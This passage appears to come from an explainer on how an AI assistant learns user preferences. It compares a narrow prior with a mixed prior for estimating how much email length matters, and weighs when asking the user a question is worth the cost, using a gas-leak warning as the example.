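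Suppose the true weight is 2 and the strength of the person's preferences averages 2. After one choice, this learner's estimate is 0.01, close to the 0.02 of the learner with the simple prior. Its estimate reaches 1.0 after four choices, while the other learner takes 100, and it reaches 1.7 after five. The new prior keeps most of the protection against a single misleading choice but lets the estimate change quickly when the evidence is consistent. These figures assume that people report how strongly they prefer an option. Learning would take longer with simple yes-or-no choices.

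### Asking when a mistake would be costly

An assistant can also ask the person which features matter, as Peng and colleagues propose. Asking about everything would be tiresome, so the assistant should decide whether to ask based on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Suppose answering a question takes the user one minute, and ignoring length would be a mistake in one situation out of 400. Asking is then worthwhile if the mistake would be worse for the user than losing 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. A gas leak warning meets that threshold, but most routine emails do not.

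The calculation works only if the assistant allows for its own estimate being wrong. The simple prior has a variance of 0.01 and so a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts a weight of 2 at 20 standard deviations from the mean. An assistant with that prior would treat such a weight as practically impossible and never ask, however high the stakes. With the mixed prior, it would still give length a 1 in 400 chance of mattering. The assistant should ask while the building manager is preparing emergency templates, because people won't want to answer questions during a gas leak.
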